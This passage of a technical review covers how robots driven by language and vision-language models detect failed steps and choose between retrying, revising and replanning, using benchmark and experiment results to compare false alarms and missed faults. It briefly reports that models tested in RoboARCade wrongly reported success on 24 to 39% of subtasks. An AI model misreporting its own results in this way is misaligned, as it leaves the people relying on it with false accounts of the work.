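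Gemma's reasoning was longer on average when its judgment was wrong (1,868 characters) than when it was right (1,464). This doesn't show that reasoning causes mistakes, because difficult recordings may lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Pacaud and colleagues found that some reasoning helps. A version of Guardian that wrote out its reasoning judged 83% of executed steps and 84% of plans correctly, compared with 80% and 78% for a version trained to answer directly. The reasoning version took 4.3 seconds per answer instead of 0.7. The researchers also found that 68 to 93% of Guardian's mistakes on three test sets began with a wrong description of the pictures, which more reasoning can't correct unless the model looks at them again.

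### What 77% means over 50 steps

About half of FailBench's attempts are failures, but a working robot fails much less often. The share of failures strongly affects how many alarms are real. As an illustration, suppose that a plan has 50 steps and each has a 5% chance of failing. On average, 2.5 steps fail and 47.5 succeed. Balanced accuracy doesn't reveal how a model's errors divide between missed faults and false alarms, so suppose also that the monitor correctly judges 77% of each:

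- Faults caught: 2.5 × 0.77 = 1.9
- Faults missed: 2.5 × 0.23 = 0.6
- False alarms: 47.5 × 0.23 = 10.9

Only 1.9 of the 12.8 alarms, or about 15%, are real. The robot would stop about 11 times when nothing was wrong and still miss a fault in many runs. These averages hold even if the monitor's errors cluster.

In general, if a share p of steps fails, and the monitor detects a share d of faults and raises a false alarm on a share f of sound steps, the share of alarms that are real is

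pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Half of this monitor's alarms would be real only if 23% of steps failed. Failure rates in ordinary recordings are lower. In the collections FailBench sampled, about 11% of REASSEMBLE's assembly actions failed, and about 7% of the labeled recordings in RH20T, a large set of remotely operated tasks, showed failures. People controlled the robots in both collections, so a robot following a language model's plan could fail more or less often.

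A bias towards success changes the balance between the two kinds of error. The next table covers 20 of these runs, with 1,000 steps and 50 faults in total. The first three monitors all have a balanced accuracy of 0.77:

| Share of faults and of sound steps judged correctly | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% and 77% (no bias) | 38.5 | 11.5 | 218.5 | 15% |
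| 60% and 94% (biased towards success) | 30 | 20 | 57 | 34% |
| 94% and 60% (biased towards failure) | 47 | 3 | 380 | 11% |
| 90% and 90% (a better monitor) | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% |

The monitor biased towards success makes the fewest errors overall, fewer even than the more accurate one in the last row. Because most steps succeed, requiring clear evidence of failure avoids many needless stops. However, the biased monitor misses 20 faults, compared with 11.5 for the unbiased monitor. This may be acceptable if the robot is sorting toys, but not if a missed fault leaves a stove on. To choose between these monitors, developers need both error rates, the expected failure rate, and the harm caused by each kind of mistake, not just balanced accuracy.

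### HelpMeOut: what counts as a mistake?

A monitor can observe every action correctly and still raise false alarms if it compares those actions with the wrong expectations. *HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated people instead of robots. The benchmark is for assistive robots that might watch over someone with dementia or a brain injury. In one example, a person making instant coffee uses a fork instead of a spoon and never stirs the drink.

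A planning program generated 20,000 episodes from 50 household tasks, and the researchers introduced mistakes into 12,000 of them. They based the frequency of each mistake mainly on clinical studies of everyday tasks. At each step, a monitor receives the name of the task, a description of the starting scene and the actions so far. It receives no images, so the test largely removes the perception errors that FailBench measures. The main test used 312 episodes with mistakes and 188 without.

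One monitor, the re-planner, also receives a formal description of the task's goal. It works out a short plan and follows the person's progress through it. If the person does something else, it plans again from the new situation. Suppose the old plan had L steps left. If the unexpected action was as useful as the planned one, the new plan should have L − 1 steps. The monitor counts the extra steps,

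Δ = length of the new plan − (L − 1),

and calculates an error score of Δ/(Δ + 1). A single extra step gives 0.5, which is enough for an alarm.

The re-planner raised an alarm in 62% of correct episodes. For example, suppose a person with one free hand has to put an apple in the fridge. The person starts at the closed fridge, and the shortest plan has five steps: open the fridge, go to the table, pick up the apple, return, and put it in. If the person goes to the table first, the shortest plan from there has six steps, because the person must either go back to open the fridge or carry the apple over and put it down to free a hand. Only four steps should have remained after the first action, so Δ is 2, the score is 0.67, and the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm is false because the person can still finish the task by the longer route.

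Wang and colleagues count a different order of steps as a mistake only if the order matters. Buttering bread before toasting it or stirring coffee before adding the last ingredient is a mistake, but laying out the cups before the plates is not. A monitor therefore needs information about which steps depend on each other, much as PLANEX needed information about which facts mattered to the rest of its plan. When the researchers gave the re-planner the exact final state of each episode, the share of correct episodes that raised false alarms fell to 33%. The final state removed some of the uncertainty about the goal, but the monitor still treated detours as errors.

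### Fewer false alarms, more missed mistakes

The best learned monitor was a neural network trained on other episodes. Before each action, it received a scene graph, which lists objects and their relationships. It raised an alarm in 12% of correct episodes, far fewer than the re-planner did. But it missed 52% of the episodes in which a mistake became visible before the end of the task.

| First alarm in episodes with such a mistake | Re-planner | Scene-graph model |
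|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 75% | 4% |
| At the mistake | 5% | 38% |
| After the mistake | 10% | 6% |
| No alarm | 10% | 52% |

The re-planner's low miss rate is misleading, since more than four in five of its first alarms came before anything had gone wrong. When the scene-graph model raised an alarm, it was usually on time. It detected most steps done in the wrong order and most visits to an irrelevant cupboard, but it missed 87% of cases where the person used the wrong object and 89% of those with the wrong tool. To detect these, a monitor needs the information that coffee should be stirred with a spoon, even though a person can physically stir it with a fork.

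Language models have more of this general knowledge, but most of those tested also had trouble deciding when to raise an alarm. The researchers tested them on a smaller set of 60 episodes, and people judged the same ones:

| Monitor | Mistakes missed | Alarm at the mistake | Correct episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 73% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 31% | 50% | 30% |
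| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 23% | 46% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 8% | 42% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, without reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are based on 26 episodes with mistakes before the end and 30 correct ones, so small differences mean little. These models are also older than the newest in RoboGrade and RoboJev. The models were prompted to assume a step was correct unless there was clear evidence of an error, but those in the table that used reasoning still raised many false alarms. GPT-5.5 performed about equally well at low and medium reasoning effort, so more reasoning didn't clearly help.

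The false-alarm rates are per episode, and each episode required about 20 judgments. If errors were independent, Claude's 30% rate would correspond to false alarms on 1.8% of judgments, and the scene-graph model's 12% rate in the main test would correspond to about 0.6%.

### Missing steps become clear only at the end

Omitted steps are the most common mistake in HelpMeOut, at about 42% of the total. They are also the hardest to confirm early, because someone who hasn't stirred their coffee yet may be planning to do so after making the toast. The benchmark therefore counts a step as omitted only once the person declares the whole task finished.

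After the task ends, the re-planner compares the final state with the goal. Treating an unmet goal as a sign of an omission produced no false alarms. The scene-graph model, which has no formal goal to check, raised an alarm at the end of 58% of the episodes with an omission.

The end of the plan is a natural time for a robot to make this check. In the earlier example of a planner that leaves out "close the fridge", an open door could still be part of a sensible plan while the robot is working. Once no steps remain, the open door is a fault if the user asked for it to be closed.

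Some omissions show up before the task ends because another step depends on the missing one. If a person packs food away before preparing it, a monitor can raise an alarm when they pack it. HelpMeOut labels this as a separate kind of mistake.

Real homes would probably produce more false alarms than these tests, because the simulated people finish one part of a task before starting the next and rarely do anything redundant. A real person might start the toast, answer the phone, open the wrong cupboard and return to the coffee. Wang and colleagues had two experts review 24 episodes without seeing the labels. The experts found 10 of 12 mistakes plausible, but the benchmark includes no recordings of actual patients.

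## From alarm to new plan: retrying, revising and replanning

After a correct alarm, the robot has to decide what to do. If its gripper has missed a bottle, it could repeat the grasp, approach from another side, write a new plan or give up. Repeating the grasp takes the least effort, but it only helps if the same grasp can work the second time. Cuzzocrea, Iannotti and colleagues built a system that chooses among these responses for CENTAURO, a physical robot with two arms (*Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation*, 2026).

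### One failed grasp and the possible responses

A VLM, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, writes the plan. For each action, it specifies the object, the arm, the side to approach from and whether to engage the gripper's claw. It then puts actions that the two arms can carry out together in the same stage, and lists each stage's preconditions and postconditions as predicates.

Before each stage, the VLM checks the preconditions against a current image. Afterwards, it checks the postconditions against one image from before the stage and one from after. It labels each condition "satisfied", "violated" or "uncertain". If any condition is violated, the stage has failed. If none is violated but at least one is uncertain, the system rebuilds its scene graph and checks again with the graph as extra evidence. If a condition is still uncertain after a limited number of attempts, the system treats it as a failure.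 DKPrompt, by contrast, keeps the stored value when its VLM's answer is uncertain, and the robot continues.

The second check may not resolve much. It adds estimates of the objects' positions from separate software, but Cuzzocrea and colleagues don't describe moving the robot's head-mounted camera. If the gripper hides the bottle in the first image, it may hide it in the next one too.

Suppose the robot has tried to pick up a bottle with its left hand:

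| What the check finds | Response | VLM calls to recover |
|---|---|---|
| The hand is holding the bottle | Continue | – |
| The gripper hides the bottle | Rebuild the scene graph and check again | – |
| The hand reached the bottle but didn't grip it properly | Repeat the same grasp | 1 |
| A box beside the bottle kept the fingers from closing | Modify the grasp, for example by approaching from the front | 2 |
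| The bottle fell and is now behind another object | Replan the rest of the task | 3 |
| The robot has used up its attempts | Abort | – |

The system chooses whether to repeat the action, modify it or replan by comparing the scene graphs from before and after the stage and consulting a log of earlier attempts. It repeats an action that made progress without finishing. It modifies an action if the arm, the side or the use of the claw seems to have caused the failure. It replans if the grasp no longer makes sense in the new scene, or if the evidence supports neither repeating nor modifying the action. It also replans if a precondition is false before the stage begins, because there is no failed action to repair. The planner receives a summary of the failure and the responses already tried, much like VLM-DEWM's discrepancy report.

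### What the finer checks added

The team ran nine tabletop scenarios 20 times each on the real robot. They compared the full system with two simpler versions, which always replanned after a failure and had a monitor that reported only success or failure. The simplest version also lacked information about whether the gripper would fit beside an object and whether the arm could reach it.

| Scenario | No reach information, yes-or-no check | Reach information, yes-or-no check | Full system |
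|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked boxes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Boxes side by side | 0% | 75% | 85% |
| Bottles on a box | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Fragile box | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Long task | 0% | 35% | 50% |
| Scene changes during the task | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Failed bottle grasp | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Failed push | 15% | 85% | 95% |
| Stacked boxes, action has no effect | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| All 180 runs | 50% | 80% | 84% |

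Most of the improvement came from giving the planner information about the robot's reach. The finer checks and responses added eight successes in 180 runs, which could be due to chance.

They more clearly reduced the number of VLM calls. Replanning takes three calls, while recovery from the failed bottle grasp took 1.1 on average because the robot usually just repeated the action. This cut the total from 10 calls per successful run to 8.1. After a failed push, the robot usually had to modify the action, and the total fell only to 9.1. When the scene changed or an action had no effect, the robot almost always had to replan, so the full system saved few calls.

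A local repair saves more time when the task is long. Based on the average duration of each call, the robot would wait about 5 seconds to repeat the bottle grasp and 14 seconds to replan. In the long task, it would wait about 8 seconds for a local repair and 54 seconds to replan.

The trials didn't include a version that kept the "uncertain" label but always replanned, so they can't separate the value of the second check from that of the responses short of full replanning. Cuzzocrea and colleagues also don't divide the monitor's errors into false alarms and missed faults. In the long task, 93% of the monitor's judgments were correct. An eight-stage schedule needs at least 16 judgments, so if errors were independent, 69% of such runs would contain at least one error (1 − 0.93^16).

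### UNMAKE: the same planner after success and failure

A robot can also recover without a separate set of responses. In *UNMAKE* (Das, Neilan and Koskinopoulou, 2026), a two-armed robot takes apart old electronics. GPT-5.1 chooses one of three skills (unscrew, extract or flip) and a target. After the skill runs, vision software checks the result and updates a state record, which GPT-5.1 uses to choose again. If a screw is still in place, the record shows this, and GPT-5.1 can try the screw again or do something else. PLANEX similarly applied the same rule after every action, but UNMAKE doesn't need written effects for each skill.

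The planner receives no images and can't write to the record. It gets no fixed order of steps, so it must infer from general knowledge that the screws come out before the lid. The experimenters allowed three attempts per target.

They ran ten trials each on a hard drive, a mini PC and a laptop, which required 11, 9 and 12 steps. For comparison, they ran five trials per device with a fixed script on the same robot. The script repeated a failed step up to twice and then moved on to the next one.

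| | Script | UNMAKE |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed without human help | 58.1% | 89.7% |
| Failed steps that a later attempt completed | 5 of 46 | 31 of 35 |
| Failures caused by an earlier unfinished step, per trial | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Times a person had to help, per trial | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Average duration | 258 s | 315 s |

The second row counts each step once. Das and colleagues instead divide recoveries by failed attempts, which gives 31 of 40 for UNMAKE and 5 of 124 for the script. That measure makes the script look worse, because one step that cannot succeed adds three failed attempts. Some of these steps involved parts the experimenters had removed before the trial.

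Of the script's 46 failed steps, 35 failed because an earlier step was unfinished, so repeating them couldn't help. An example is trying to lift a lid with a screw still in it. If all five of the script's recoveries were among the other 11 failures, it recovered from 45% of those. Much of UNMAKE's advantage therefore came from avoiding steps that couldn't work yet.

Most of the steps that UNMAKE itself left unfinished were ones it never attempted. On the laptop, it left 22 of 120 steps unfinished and had not attempted 19 of them. The laptop was complete at the start of every trial, and Das and colleagues didn't log why the planner skipped these steps. Finding such omissions would require comparing the final state with the goal, as HelpMeOut does.

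The vision software can also put errors into the record. The classifier that checks screws was right on 16 of 18 test images, all from the devices used in training. One of its two mistakes was on an image of a removed part, and the same mistake during a trial could send the screwdriver back to an empty hole. In ten further trials on another brand of hard drive, absent from the main object detector's training data, UNMAKE completed 90.9% of the steps.

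### What went wrong on Mobipick

UNMAKE's software checks every result automatically. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026), the planner, OpenAI's o3, decides for itself when to check. The researchers tested it on Mobipick, a physical wheeled robot with one arm that carried tools between three tables. They then adapted it to Valdemar, a farm robot, but ran those tests only in simulation. They describe what happened without counting failures, so there are no rates. They observed several kinds of problem:

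- Stale information. Mobipick sometimes put an object on a table without checking for free space. In a longer task, it put down a box based on an old view of the table. This worked only because the table still had plenty of room.
- Irregular checks. The planner had a tool for detecting events such as an emergency stop. It sometimes neglected the tool and sometimes called it several times in a row, and changes to the prompt didn't solve the problem.
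- Late checks. The planner could react only between actions. If Valdemar's battery ran low just after it set off, it would keep driving away from the charger until it arrived.
- Varying behavior. When nobody specified a charging level, the planner chose 80%, 90% or 100% in different runs.

In one episode, the robot Mobipick returned to a failed plan. A user asked it for a tool to drive screws, and it chose a screwdriver, although its prompt described the screwdriver as harder to grasp than the power drill. The planned movement would have hit the table, so the user pressed the emergency stop. The planner detected the stop and waited, but once the stop was released, it tried the screwdriver again. It switched to the drill only when the user asked for it.

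Lima and colleagues use a second language model to decide when the planner should give up. This model checks the log and triggers another attempt if the planner has only described a feasible task without trying it. If repeated physical failures have blocked progress, it ends the task and reports the cause. This is more flexible than a fixed limit, but it depends on the second model interpreting the log correctly.

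### Replanning before a failure

An earlier alarm can prevent a failure that would be hard to repair. *ProAct-VLM* (Ahmed, Moured and colleagues, 2026) describes an arm that sorts objects into two baskets while software tracks the scene more than 20 times a second. If an object appears or disappears, or the user changes the goal, the arm stops and a VLM writes a new plan. For example, if someone removes a banana the arm was about to pick up, the system can replan without the arm first grasping at empty space.

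This monitor compares the scene with the previous one, not with an expected state. It can therefore miss a failed grasp that leaves the object on the table, since nothing has appeared or disappeared. It also replans after harmless changes. In one test, someone added a baseball to the correct basket. The old plan would still have worked, but the system asked for a new one. Ahmed and colleagues had five models write ten plans each for this situation:

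| Model | New plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 of 10 |

Sixteen of the 50 new plans were bad plans that replaced good ones. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but each needless replan would still interrupt the robot. Ahmed and colleagues argue that their system avoids the collisions and wasted movements that come with replanning after a failure, but they don't measure the difference.

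*Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning* (Yu, Chae and colleagues, 2026) adds a step between noticing a difference and replanning. Before each subtask, the system compares the current scene graph with stored graphs of scenes in which the same subtask was possible. Each stored graph gets a similarity score, which is the average of separate scores for the objects, their relations and the number of relations each object has. If no stored graph scores at least 0.85, a language model judges whether the difference matters. If the difference doesn't matter, the robot continues and the system stores the new scene as another reference.

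The language model is necessary because the score can't distinguish harmless differences from harmful ones. Suppose the stored scene has a pot, a mug and a coffee machine on a counter, which makes four objects and three relations. A spoon on the counter adds one object and one relation, so the first two parts of the score are at most 4/5 and 3/4. The third is below 1 because the counter has gained a relation, so the average is below (0.80 + 0.75 + 1)/3 = 0.85. An apple on the pot gives the same score, but the robot has to remove the apple before it can use the pot.

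The first spoon requires one call to the language model, and later scenes like it require none. But the system stores a scene as soon as the language model approves it, before the subtask has succeeded. If the model wrongly approves the apple, similar scenes can later pass without a check.

Yu and colleagues tested the system in simulated homes against one that replanned after each failed subtask. The success rate rose from 68% to 72% on 100 failures from RoboFail and from 67% to 79% on 150 of the team's own. Average task time on the same two sets fell from 130 to 111 seconds and from 169 to 143 seconds. Every test case contained a failure, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate or the time lost to harmless differences.

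*Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) did measure the effects of unnecessary replanning, also in simulation. Its robot discovers hidden objects while it puts away groceries or grills meat. It normally replans only if a new object needs an action that the plan doesn't include, or blocks a planned placement. When the researchers made it replan for every new object, planning took 64 seconds longer per kitchen run, and success stayed at 95%. In the grilling tasks, success fell from 26 to 23 of 30 runs, which could be due to chance.

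How much of the plan the robot rewrites also affects its success. It succeeded in 64 of 70 runs with small corrections inserted into the existing plan, but in 47 when the VLM rewrote everything that remained. Each rewrite can introduce errors into steps that were correct, and MOON's break-even calculation includes this risk.

### When a new plan repeats the failure

Retrying works well if failures are random. In an *AEROS* (2026) test with the failure rate set to 50%, one retry raised success from 49% to 79%. Success reached 100% when the robot could also reset its alignment before planning again. But if the robot has a bottle's position wrong, it can reach for the same empty spot on every retry. A new plan based on that position will also fail, even if its steps are sensible.

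Each failed attempt therefore makes it more likely that the observed state is wrong. Suppose this is true in 10% of cases at the start, that a grasp then never works, and that it otherwise works 80% of the time. After k failures in a row, the probability that the state is wrong is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2^k).

| Failed attempts so far | Probability that the state is wrong | Probability that the next attempt works |
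|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 72% |
| 1 | 36% | 51% |
| 2 | 74% | 21% |
| 3 | 93% | 5% |

With these numbers, one retry is reasonable, but after the second failure the robot should look again before it moves. A fourth attempt from the same information would be almost useless.

In *RoboARCade*, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in simulation with general AI models that steered robot arms directly, without ready-made skills. When GPT-6 Astra had the right approach but missed slightly, its next attempt succeeded 33% of the time. Misunderstandings of the scene were much more persistent. Across all the models, the share of subtasks in which the model understood the scene correctly rose by at most 1.8 percentage points between the first and fifth attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated a wrong approach on 76% of its retries. The models also wrongly reported success on 24 to 39% of the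 subtasks they attempted, and in those cases they didn't retry.

Replanning from new images doesn't guarantee recovery either. In *VLCP* (2026), a model repeatedly looks at the scene and rewrites the robot's control code. The robot later lifted the object in 15 of the 55 runs with a failed grasp, after a median of three replans.

A false alarm can also give the planner a wrong state. In *FRAMES*, Periasami, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on a simulated humanoid that a person operated. It detected 48 of 50 failures and accepted 46 of 50 successes. In one false alarm, the robot had put a box down correctly, but the monitor reported that the robot was still holding it. A planner that used this report might have the robot try to place the box again. The researchers have not yet tested the full recovery loop.

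A retry limit stops the robot from repeating such errors forever, but the robot needs new evidence to correct them. *Cybo-Waiter* (2026), a system for humanoids, can change the camera's viewpoint or wait for a clearer image, locate the objects again and adjust the movement. A new viewpoint can help when another image from the same place would lead to the same mistake. Each subtask has its own retry limit, after which a VLM replans the remaining steps.

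The robot also has to decide where to resume. As Qin and colleagues point out, a failed attempt often leaves the scene partly changed, so the robot can either continue from there or first restore a known arrangement. Continuing preserves progress, but the robot must correctly identify what has changed. If it has knocked over the bottle and its record still shows the old position, it must find the bottle even to restore the starting arrangement.
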